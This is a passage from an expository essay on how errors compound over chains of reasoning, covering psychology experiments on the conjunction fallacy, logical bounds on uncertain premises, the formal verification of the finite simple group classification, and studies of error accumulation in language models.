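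The averaging rule explains everyone else less well. An average of two different numbers is always above the lower one, so a strict averager would commit the fallacy on every unequal pair. Even with random error in the estimates, the fallacy should occur at least half of the time, because half of the errors would push the estimate up. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) make this objection and cite an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon in which the rate varied from 7 to 84 percent depending on the pair of events.

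### Noise in correct reasoning

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory rather than use a shortcut, but work from an unreliable memory. To estimate the chance of an event, a person goes through remembered occasions and counts those on which it happened. Each memory has a small probability $d$ of being misread, so that the person counts an event that didn't happen or misses one that did.

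Suppose the event really happened on a share $P$ of the occasions. The person counts a fraction $1 - d$ of those correctly and also counts, by mistake, a fraction $d$ of the rest. The average estimate is therefore

$$(1 - d)P + d(1 - P) = (1 - 2d)P + d.$$

Misreadings push estimates toward one half. They don't cancel out when an event is rare, because there are more chances to count it by mistake than to miss it. With a misreading rate of $d = 0.05$, a true probability of 0.05 produces an average estimate of 0.095, and a true probability of 0.95 produces one of 0.905.

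In their 2016 paper, Costello and Watts add some extra noise, $\Delta d$, for conjunctions, since recognising an occasion as both A and B takes two decisions instead of one:

$$\text{estimate} = [1 - 2(d + \Delta d)]\,P(A \text{ and } B) + (d + \Delta d).$$

They fitted this account to experiments in which people looked at twenty coloured shapes and estimated, for example, the chance that a random one was a red square. The best-fitting values were $d = 0.05$ and $\Delta d = 0.04$. With these values, the predicted estimate for the standard chain of twenty steps is 0.38, or 0.37 without the extra noise. The true probability is 0.358, so the error is almost too small to matter. For five steps at 95 percent, the account predicts an underestimate, 0.72 instead of 0.77. The proportional error is large only for very unlikely conjunctions. A hundred steps at 95 percent have a 0.6 percent chance of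 all being right, and noise would raise the estimate to about 9.5 percent.

The best evidence for the noise account is that biases in related probability estimates cancel out, as it predicts. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) always equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). If noise distorts all four estimates in the same way, the distortions should cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. Costello and Watts found that each kind of estimate was biased, but the difference between the sums was close to zero on average. However, as they acknowledge, the averaging model predicts the same result if people put more weight on the higher probability when they answer "or" questions.

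Noise also doesn't easily account for the size of the errors. It raises an estimate most when the true probability is zero, and even then by no more than $d + \Delta d$, which is 0.09 at the fitted values. The Basel students who worked from memory overestimated the probability of pairs of draws by about 0.20. Even in the shape experiments, people judged conjunctions with a true probability of 0.4 at 0.50 and 0.51, while the model gives 0.42.

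Nilsson and colleagues looked for noise in the answers of individuals. If fallacies come from random fluctuation, the people with the most erratic estimates should commit the most of them. In the first experiment, students' rates of fallacies were unrelated to the inconsistency of their answers, with correlations of 0.00 in one round and 0.08 in the other. In the second experiment, six of the students who could see their own estimates committed the fallacy in more than 90 percent of cases in the last round. They were also the most consistent group, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their answers in successive rounds.

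Costello and Watts can partly reply by pointing to the extra noise for conjunctions. It can raise the average estimate for a conjunction above that for one of its components, making the fallacy the usual answer rather than an accident. But this takes a lot of extra noise unless the conjunction is almost as likely as the component. For two boxes in which 25 and 40 percent of the marbles are coloured, the extra noise $\Delta d$ would have to exceed about 0.17, four times the fitted value.

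Fisk and Pidgeon's data allow a closer comparison. Their subjects judged ten scenarios, including Linda, with pairs of events that were both likely, both unlikely or one of each. Costello and Watts list the average judgments beside those of their simulation. Applying the averaging rule, with its weight of 0.8, to the same component estimates gives these results:

| Pair of events | People's estimates | Averaging | Noise simulation |
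|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| One likely, one unlikely | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Both unlikely | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Averaging predicts the estimates very well when at least one of the events is likely, while noise predicts estimates that are much too low for mixed pairs like the one about Linda. For two unlikely events, both predict estimates that are too high, and averaging is further off. The simulation matched the rates of the fallacy much better than it matched the estimates, but those rates were also one of its inputs. Steps in competent reasoning belong in the first row, where the two accounts make nearly the same predictions for pairs, but over twenty steps their predictions differ by more than half the probability scale.

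### Treating a probable belief as certain

In both the anchoring and averaging explanations, people keep the uncertainty of each component in mind but combine the uncertainties badly. People may also treat a belief as certain once they use it to reach the next one.

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, told people about a lake that had lost two kinds of animal. One species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species together could have done so. Among the 72 people who consistently rated the simple explanation at least as likely, the average probabilities were 66 percent for it and 34 percent for the rival. They then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria. If A is the simple explanation, B the rival and Z the bacteria, the correct calculation is

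$$P(Z) = P(Z \mid A)P(A) + P(Z \mid B)P(B).$$

The instructions varied whether bacteria "occasionally" or "usually" followed each cause. Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the simple explanation raised the average estimate from 60 to 71, but the same change for the rival left it at 59. People had just given the rival a one-in-three chance, but they made their predictions as if the simple explanation were certain.

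On its own, this experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. The rival explanation had about half the weight of the simple one, so changing its wording should have moved the estimates by only about five points. When Johnson and colleagues calculated how much each participant's estimate should have moved, the shortfall was statistically significant, but a Bayesian test found only weak evidence for it. The case rests more on later replication across eight studies in *Belief digitization*, where Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) report the same neglect after making one hypothesis more plausible than the other in several different ways. They think that people have trouble imagining outcomes in more than one hypothetical world and so settle on one. *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, by Johnson and Hill, extends the finding to forecasts of asset prices.

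People can understand the problem and still neglect the rival cause. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues stated that the two causes had chances of about 65 and 35 percent, and that "occasionally" meant about 20 percent of the time and "usually" about 80 percent. People then took the rival into account, and changing its wording raised their estimates from 34 to 48, two-thirds of the correct increase of 21 points. Without the numbers for "occasionally" and "usually", people ignored the rival again, even though they knew that its chance was 35 percent. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a full set of numbers turns the task into a mathematics problem.

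Writing down the less likely possibility can also help. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, showed people drawings by several children and asked them to predict the colour of a new square. One child had probably drawn it, but another might have, and taking both into account changed the best prediction. People who named the most likely child and gave a probability only for that child used both possibilities in 34 percent of their predictions, compared with 69 percent for people who wrote down a probability for every child. Both groups gave the most likely child a probability of about 70 percent.

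For a chain of reasoning, the consequence of such rounding is that each accepted step drops out of the calculation. In the product rule, its reliability becomes 1. Someone who has accepted nineteen steps and is considering the last one is left with

$$1 \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 \times 0.95 = 0.95,$$

and with complete certainty after accepting that one too. This is almost the same prediction as for averaging, but the two part ways over a weak step. Suppose that step 7 has a reliability of only 0.60. An averager who puts 0.8 of the weight on it arrives at 0.67. A person who found step 7 more likely right than wrong, accepted it and moved on would still say 0.95. The true figure is 0.23.

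The idea that people round from one stage to the next goes back to the early 1970s, when psychologists studied multistage inference, in which people draw one conclusion from another. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) used one name for it in their title, *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes two versions. People using the "as if" strategy treat an uncertain report as perfectly reliable. Those using the "best guess" strategy focus on the most likely state of affairs at each stage, largely ignore the others, and may then lower the final estimate somewhat to allow for doubt.

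*Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) reports one of the few experiments that varied the number of inferences. It gave 18 enlisted soldiers 24 problems about identifying an unknown army division. Some problems gave information about the division directly. Others gave information about a battalion, so the soldiers had to infer the type of battalion and from that the type of division. Others gave information about a company, which added another stage. Each added stage weakens the evidence about the division. The soldiers adjusted their estimates for the strength of the links, but not enough. The more stages there were, the more extreme their estimates were compared with the correct ones.

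People do not always round probabilities all the way up to certainty, though. Johnson gave 22 soldiers reports from sources of stated reliability and asked for the odds in favour of one of two hypotheses. Their odds fell as reliability fell, which would not have happened if they had treated the reports as certain, but the odds fell too slowly. The soldiers were mostly more cautious than the evidence warranted, and became overconfident only with the least reliable sources, whose reports they did not discount enough.

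### Where the explanations disagree

Random walks distinguish the accounts fairly well. When $p$ is 0.6 and the true chance of finishing at or above the start is 0.83, averaging the ten stages gives 0.60, as does anchoring with no adjustment, and this matches the answers that Gneezy and Das describe. Noise at the fitted values would lower the estimate only to 0.77, and people would have to misread about a third of their memories to reach 0.60. Rounding would instead raise the estimate, because a person who took the likelier move as certain at every stage would be sure that the walk ends above its starting point.

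That doesn't necessarily count against rounding in general, because the people in these experiments knew the probability of each stage. The lake experiments suggest that people round much less when all the numbers are in front of them than when they have to rely on their own beliefs. So rounding is a poor explanation for errors with spinners and marbles, where people rely little on their own beliefs, and could add to errors only in tasks such as following an argument.

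Anchoring does not easily explain the results from the Basel students who could see their own estimates. A number on the screen should be at least as strong an anchor as one in memory, yet these students overestimated pairs by less than half as much as the others. Anchoring can explain this only if people also adjust further when they have less to remember. Averaging can explain it without that assumption if people average because multiplication is too demanding.

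The results from Fischhoff's blank spinners seem at first to favour anchoring. For a joint chance of 25 percent, the correct answer was to colour 63 percent of each disc. An averager should have coloured 25 percent, and someone with the fitted amount of noise about 58 percent. People actually coloured 38 percent on average, which looks as if they started at 25 and moved a third of the way to 63.

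But the same average would result if a third of the people multiplied correctly and the rest averaged. This is true of anchoring in general, as rearranging its formula shows:

$$p - k(p - p^n) = (1 - k)\,p + k\,p^n.$$

The right-hand side also equals the mean answer of a group in which a share $k$ of the people multiply and the rest average. We therefore can't distinguish insufficient adjustment from this kind of mixture using group means alone, and most of the older experiments report little besides group means.

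Individual answers suggest that the subjects were, at least in part, a mixture of people who rarely committed the fallacy and people who usually did. In the last round of the Basel experiment, 8 of the 20 students who could see their estimates committed it in fewer than 10 percent of cases and 6 in more than 90 percent. The answers of the other 6 barely correlated from one round to the next (0.14 on average), so they do not seem to have been following a steady rule, such as adjusting partway. Fischhoff's spinner subjects were also divided, but even the coherent ones overestimated the less likely sets, so they were not simply multiplying.

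If people differ in this way, the estimate of 0.65 for twenty steps at 95 percent would poorly predict any one person's answer. Some would answer close to 0.36 and others close to 0.95.

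## When multiplying step reliabilities gives the wrong figure

Multiplying twenty step reliabilities of 95 percent gives a 36 percent chance that every step is right. This figure is correct if 95 percent is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, even if the steps depend on one another. But people usually know only how often such steps are right overall, averaged over easy and hard problems and over good and bad beginnings. In that case, the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent.

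The product also gives only the chance that a single chain, as first written, contains no errors. A chain with an error can still lead to the right conclusion if the reasoner goes back and fixes the error, has a second argument for the same conclusion, or made the error in a step that the conclusion doesn't need.

### Errors that bunch together or spread out

Suppose 100 rationales have twenty steps each, and each step is wrong in exactly five of them. Each step is then 95 percent reliable, and there are 100 errors in all, however the errors are distributed. If they all fall in the same five rationales, the other 95 are flawless, but if they are spread as evenly as possible, every rationale contains one.

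No other arrangement gives a more extreme result. The steps can't all be right more often than the least reliable one is, which sets the upper limit. The rationales with an error can't outnumber the errors, which sets the lower limit. If $p_i$ is the overall reliability of step $i$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

If each of twenty steps is 95 percent reliable, the reliability of the whole chain can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how the errors are related. If each step is 99 percent reliable, the range is 80 to 99 percent, so dependence between steps matters much less when the steps are very reliable.

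The product rule still holds at both extremes, but its factors are no longer all 0.95. When every rationale has exactly one error, step 1 is right in 95 of the 100, step 2 is right in 90 of those 95, and so on. Only five rationales reach step 20 without an earlier error, and step 20 is wrong in all five. The product 95/100 × 90/95 × … × 0/5 is therefore zero.

Errors often bunch together simply because some problems are harder than others. Suppose that half the problems are so easy that every step is right, while on the other half each step has a 90 percent chance. The average step is still 95 percent reliable, but the chance that all twenty are right is

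$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^{20} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9^{20} = 0.5 + 0.061 = 0.561.$$

If every step of a rationale so far is right, the problem is probably easy. The chance that a step is right, given that all earlier steps were, therefore rises from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.988 at step 20. Multiplying these twenty probabilities gives 0.561 again.

Differences in reliability between problems always raise the result above $p^n$, while differences between the steps of a single chain lower it, though usually not by much. For example, a chain of ten perfect steps and ten independent steps at 90 percent averages 95 percent per step, and all twenty are right 34.9 percent of the time, compared with the 35.8 percent that $p^n$ gives.

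### What uncertain premises can guarantee

The lower limit has a counterpart in the philosopher Ernest Adams's work on logic. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. Adams calls the probability that a statement is false its *uncertainty*. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Suppes in 1966. If three premises each have a 5 percent chance of being false, the conclusion is at least 85 percent probable, however the errors are related.

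Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add a partial converse. If the argument needs every premise, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, and if that sum is one or more, the conclusion can be certainly false. To guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero from premises with uncertainty $\varepsilon$, a reasoner must therefore use fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them or build in redundancy. At 5 percent uncertainty, that means fewer than twenty premises. The standard example has exactly twenty, so logic alone guarantees nothing, and the whole 36 percent comes from the assumption about how the errors are related.

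Applying this to a rationale means also counting each inference, such as "if 45 square metres remain, two coats take 9 litres", as a premise. Adams and Levine leave out conditional statements whose reliability is itself a conditional probability. They note that the limit for those statements can be a product instead of a sum, as in the product rule.

### Does independence give an upper bound?

An appendix to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* wrongly defends the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^L$ as an upper bound on the chance that a solution of $L$ moves is fully correct. It argues that real errors tend to be positively correlated, since one error makes the next move harder, and that such correlations "can only reduce the actual success rate".

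Suppose that each of twenty steps has a 95 percent chance of being right if all the earlier steps were right, and that a single error makes every later step wrong. This is the strongest possible way for one error to lead to others. The chance of a flawless chain is still 0.95^20, or about 0.358, because the chain fails at its first error and later errors don't change that. Multiplying as if the steps were independent therefore gives the exact figure, and the correlation between errors doesn't affect it.

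The share of steps that are right does fall, to 61 percent. Anyone who measured that average and assumed independence would calculate the chance of a flawless chain as 0.61²⁰, or about 1 in 20,000, when the true chance is better than 1 in 3. With the average reliability held fixed, positive correlation raises the chance of a flawless chain in this example. A chain of two steps shows why. If each step is right 95 percent of the time overall, and the second always fails when the first does, then the second must always be right when the first is. Both are therefore right 95 percent of the time, compared with 90.25 percent under independence.

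The formula gives too high a figure when reliability declines along the chain even without an earlier error, perhaps because the later steps are harder. If reliability falls evenly from 95 percent at the first step to 90 percent at the twentieth, the chance of completing all twenty steps without an error is 0.21.

In the puzzle experiments, success is also easier than the formula assumes. A model solves a puzzle if it reaches the goal through legal positions in at most twice the minimum number of moves, so it can take a wrong turn and recover. With a 5 percent error rate, the formula predicts about 60 percent success on the ten-block version of a block-stacking puzzle, but the best model achieved 75 percent. According to the appendix, this means the model's error rate was below 5 percent. That may be true, but the model could also have beaten the prediction by recovering from wrong turns.

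### Repairing a chain

Correcting errors along the way can greatly raise the chance that a chain of reasoning is sound. If a reasoner makes an error in 5 percent of steps but catches and fixes four errors in five, only 1 percent of steps stay wrong. Over twenty steps, this raises the chance that the finished chain is sound from 36 to 82 percent. In general, fixing a share $r$ of the errors multiplies the error rate by $1 - r$.

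This assumes that checking does no harm. Suppose the same reasoner also changes one right step in a hundred into a wrong one while checking. The error rate is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 1.95 percent, and the chance of a sound chain is 67 percent. Repairing a mistake also requires redoing every step that depends on it. Someone who notices at line 5 of the paint calculation that line 3 left out the door has to redo line 4 as well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes self-correction as routine in language models, though how often it succeeds is a separate question.

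### A second route to the conclusion

Suppose a reasoner derives the same conclusion twice, by separate chains of twenty steps, each step 95 percent reliable. If the two derivations fail independently, the chance that both are faulty is 0.642², or 0.41, so there is a 59 percent chance that at least one is sound. A third independent derivation raises this to 74 percent.

The benefit shrinks when the derivations share steps. If both start with the same ten steps and only the last ten differ, the chance that at least one is sound is 0.599 × (1 − 0.401²), or 50 percent. If they always fail on the same problems, the second derivation adds nothing. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly say that taking the majority of several answers sampled from a model helps when the answers contain different errors, as they often do with slips in reasoning, but not when the model lacks a fact and every answer contains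 the same error.

Having at least one sound derivation is also of limited use if the reader doesn't know which one it is. Agreement between the derivations' answers is some evidence that the shared answer is right. If a faulty chain still answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, one derivation's answer is right 68 percent of the time, and an answer that two independent derivations share is right 82 percent of the time. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the answer is a large number, because two unrelated mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong number. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) formalizes the general idea by modelling mathematicians as reasoners who make random errors. In that model, several distinct lines of reasoning for a claim justify more confidence in it, other things being equal.

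### Load-bearing steps

A single chain can also contain redundancy. A *load-bearing step* is one whose failure would leave the conclusion unsupported. Steps that only illustrate a point, or explore an approach that the reasoner later drops, are not load-bearing. If only eight of twenty steps are load-bearing, and each is 95 percent reliable, the probability that the conclusion remains supported is at least 0.95⁸, or 66 percent.

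Adams allows a premise to be fully essential to an argument, partly essential, or not essential at all. The measure uses groups of premises whose removal would make the argument fail, but only if every member is removed. A premise's *degree of essentialness* is one divided by the size of the smallest such group that includes it. Multiplying each premise's uncertainty by this number gives a tighter limit on the uncertainty of the conclusion.

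The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an argument with four premises, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion requires the first premise and either the second or the third, while the fourth is irrelevant. Adding the uncertainties gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty, but weighting them by how essential each premise is (1, ½, ½ and 0) lowers that limit to 3/11.

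Adams and Levine give a larger example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. It follows from the full set of reports that exactly 629 of them are Democrats, but few people would trust that conclusion. That at least 600 are Democrats seems much safer, because it doesn't depend on any particular report.

Suppose each report has a 1 percent chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 1 in 25,000. For fewer than 600 to be Democrats, at least 30 of the 629 reports must be false, and on average only 6.29 are. Even in the worst case, where false reports come in batches of exactly 30, this could happen in no more than 6.29/30 of such surveys, or 21 percent. So the weaker conclusion, that at least 600 are Democrats, is at least 79 percent probable however the errors depend on one another, and practically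 certain if they are independent.

A step can even be false without making the conclusion false, as long as the part the conclusion depends on is true. In the paint example, forgetting the door gave an area of 48 square metres instead of 45. But the room needs four tins for any area more than 37.5 square metres and no more than 50, so both figures give the same answer.

It can be hard to tell which errors matter. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that a reader had found a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's papers, but the main theorem of that part of the paper didn't need the lemma. The same reader, and apparently the journal's referee, had missed an earlier wrong description of a key definition that affected all the later results. The mathematician believed that this could be fixed too, with some fiddly work.

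### A proof of 15,000 pages

The hardest case for the product rule is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that gives a complete list of these groups. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

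If each page has a 99.9 percent chance of being free of error, independently of the others, the chance that no page is faulty is

$$0.999^{15{,}000} \approx e^{-15} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) treats this as a paradox about proofs in general, which people commonly regard as the gold standard of certainty.

Mathematicians knew that this proof had faults. After announcing the classification in 1983, they found that they had not fully analysed one large case, the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, according to *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018). In a 2004 survey, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that mathematicians had found other gaps over two decades and quickly filled most of them. In *Highly complex proofs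 and implications of such proofs* (2005), he called it impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error.

Aschbacher nevertheless considered the proof robust, because each gap had taken only a moderate amount of work to fill and had left the main lines intact. Davies (2004) disagreed in *Whither Mathematics?*, arguing that if a proof is a chain, replacing the bad links found so far doesn't show that the remaining links are good. Even if the proof is more like a web, which can survive many broken threads, it could still have a hole large enough that a simple group is missing from the list.

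The AI company Axiom settled the question in October 2026. Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by its staff rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result is 43.1 million lines long. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. In 34 places, the agents had to depart more significantly from the published argument, but the theorem still held.

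The worst problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list is complete. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion with counterexamples. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) names the proof's author as John Walter and one of the counterexamples as the group PSL₂(49). Correcting the wording wouldn't have been enough, because the proof needed the false assertion. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and its system then proved a new result that led to the theorem by another route. The rest of the formal proof follows the original one, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

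The calculation therefore correctly predicted that the published proof contained errors. If the 34 departures represent 34 faulty pages, about 99.8 percent of pages were free of serious error, which is worse than the 99.9 percent in the example. It would have been a mistake to infer that the theorem was probably false, or even that its proof could not be repaired.

Mathematicians could repair all 34 faults because a theorem can be true however many bad arguments have been given for it, and specialists often have reasons to believe an intermediate claim besides the proof on the page. Had the repairs been independent, each with a 95 percent chance of success, all 34 would have succeeded only 17 percent of the time. Davies recalls that when a student asked him to justify his use of a classical theorem, he couldn't find a sufficiently general version in any book. He was confident throughout that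 it was true, and he wrote out a proof in four pages.

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* gives a broader account of this confidence. Each path of argument between two claims weakens exponentially with its length, but the number of distinct paths grows. If people also reason backwards, from the success of a claim's consequences to the truth of the claim, their confidence can jump from doubt to near certainty. This is a model of belief, and a jump in confidence doesn't make a claim true. For the classification, the computer check provides the proof.

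None of this carries over directly to unreviewed reasoning. Specialists had used the classification and searched it for gaps for decades before Axiom began, so the remaining errors were ones that all this use and checking had not removed. Repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem took experts and new mathematics. Someone who reads a rationale once and grades it does not repair it, and a newly written rationale may have no second route to its conclusion.

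The classification is also a favourable case, because it turned out to be true. Huxiu recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, discovered while lecturing in 1999 and 2000 that a key lemma in his earlier work was wrong and that he couldn't save it as stated. In 1998 someone had proposed a counterexample to another of his results, from 1989, but he didn't confirm that the result was false until 2013.

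## How errors accumulate in the reasoning of language models

The chance that a language model's chain of reasoning contains no errors depends on the reliability of each step. The simplest assumption is that every step is equally reliable. But reliability could fall if the growing text makes each new step harder, or rise if the hard decisions come early. Models may also catch and correct some of their errors.

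On short chains, these possibilities look much alike. Suppose a model gets twenty steps right in a row 82 percent of the time, as it would with a steady error rate of 1 percent. One formula covers steady, rising and falling rates:

$$P(n \text{ steps right}) = e^{-0.2\,(n/20)^k}.$$

The error rate is constant if $k = 1$, rises along the chain if $k > 1$, and falls if $k < 1$. At 20 steps, the chance of success is 82 percent for every value of $k$. At 100 steps, it is 64 percent for $k = 0.5$, 37 percent for $k = 1$, and 0.7 percent for $k = 2$.

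### LeCun's argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the constant-rate assumption famous. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. If every token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, and no error is repaired, a text of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 percent, this probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

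The formula is consistent with the long, coherent texts that models already write only if the rate of harmful errors per token is far below 1 percent. At one harmful error per 100,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens would be right 99 percent of the time.

Arbuzov and colleagues reply that errors are not spread evenly over the tokens. They distinguish $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

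$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

(Here $k$ is a number of tokens, not the exponent above.) They cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and other experiments in which changing a well-chosen 5 to 10 percent of the tokens was enough to reverse a model's decision.

If key tokens are wrong 1 percent of the time and the others never are, a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones is right 40 percent of the time, compared with 1 in 23,000 if every token had that error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9 percent, the chance of being right still falls exponentially with length, and for a text of 10,000 tokens it is about 1 in 8,500. The reply therefore holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, because even a book-length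 argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Their assumption is more plausible for prose than for a calculation, because an essay can get longer without making more claims that matter. A calculation with twice as many dependent operations has twice as many places where an error can occur. A token's dependence on distant context also doesn't necessarily make a model likely to get it wrong.

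### Error rates that rise along the chain

Sinha and colleagues tested the constant-rate assumption with a task whose steps are trivial. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to exceed 4.5 percent per turn to produce that many failures, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn.

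To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier totals were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, though it was nearly perfect for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Planting errors lowered accuracy further, and the more errors they planted, the further it fell, even in the largest models. They call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a series of mistakes with another.

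The runs with only right answers in the history measure the step reliability that the product rule uses. Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it lowers the share of right steps and the chance of recovery, but not the chance of a flawless chain. It also seems avoidable, since versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of errors as with a clean one.

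Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, fit a rising error rate to harder puzzles. The model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth, from 1 to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Guo and colleagues assume that the error rate at step $i$ is $\varepsilon_0 + ci$, which limits the chance of a flawless chain of $m$ steps to about

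$$\exp\!\left(-\varepsilon_0 m - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

For GPT-4o, they estimate $\varepsilon_0$ at 0.02 and $c$ at 0.001. The error rate then rises from about 2 percent at the first step to 5 percent at the thirtieth and 7 percent at the fiftieth. For comparison, the last column below shows a constant error rate of 2.5 percent, chosen to match the result at depth 10.

| Depth | GPT-4o's accuracy | Rising rate | Constant rate |
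|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| 50 | under 10% beyond this depth | 10% | 29% |

The rising rate matches well partly because Guo and colleagues fitted it to these results. Their statistical test on 5,000 individual puzzles, which rejected the constant rate, is better evidence. But the test does not establish that the model gets worse as it goes along. A model has to find the moves as well as carry them out, so a puzzle that needs 50 swaps may be harder from the first swap. Guo and colleagues inferred the error rates from overall accuracy and did not measure how often the model made a mistake when all its earlier steps were correct.

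The twelve models tested, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell to 50 percent accuracy at puzzle depths between 19 and 31. Telling the models to reason longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On puzzles deeper than 20, giving them a search program raised accuracy from 17–42 percent to 76–94 percent.

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report an even steeper decline in chains of 1 to 12 arithmetic steps. Each step adds, subtracts or multiplies using a small number and passes the result to the next. The seven models, all released in 2024 or 2025, were Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o Mini solved every problem of up to four steps and none of five or more. No model solved a 12-step problem.

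Patil and colleagues say compounding errors caused accuracy to drop from 100 percent to zero between four and five steps, and illustrate this with a 5 percent error rate per step. But at that rate 54 percent of twelve-step chains would still be right, so the drop must have some other cause. Running totals could reach hundreds of thousands, which makes later multiplications harder, but that hardly explains such a sudden drop. Some of the numbers are also doubtful. Patil and colleagues report accuracies of 25 percent at certain lengths, which is impossible with the stated 50 problems per length because a quarter of 50 is 12.5.

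Newer models that reason before answering can handle far longer chains of simple steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one answer while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If every step has to be right, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. But a sum is an easy kind of chain because a model can add the numbers in separate groups.

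### Errors that grow or shrink

A step can also be slightly wrong rather than simply right or wrong. If each step introduces an error of size $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the error it inherits by $a$, the total after $n$ steps is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}).$$

With $a = 1.5$, the error is about 21 times $\varepsilon$ after six steps and 6,600 times $\varepsilon$ after twenty. With $a = 0.5$, the error stays below $2\varepsilon$ however long the chain is.

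Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, found that errors grew in some procedures and shrank in others. They trained small language models to carry out procedures such as finding the shortest path through a network of ten points. Over one to six steps, the penalty for building on the model's own earlier output, instead of correct steps, grew faster than the number of steps. They also trained very simple models to perform gradient descent, a method that approaches an answer by repeated adjustment. In these models, each step shrank the errors left by earlier ones, and longer chains ended closer to the right answer. Whether errors build up depends partly on the procedure. A procedure that keeps returning to the original data can recover from an error that would ruin a calculation in which each line uses only the line before.

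### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that on longer and more realistic tasks, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Ord drew on tests by the research organisation METR, which ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task took people. If the proposal is right, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The reason might be that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can make the whole task fail.

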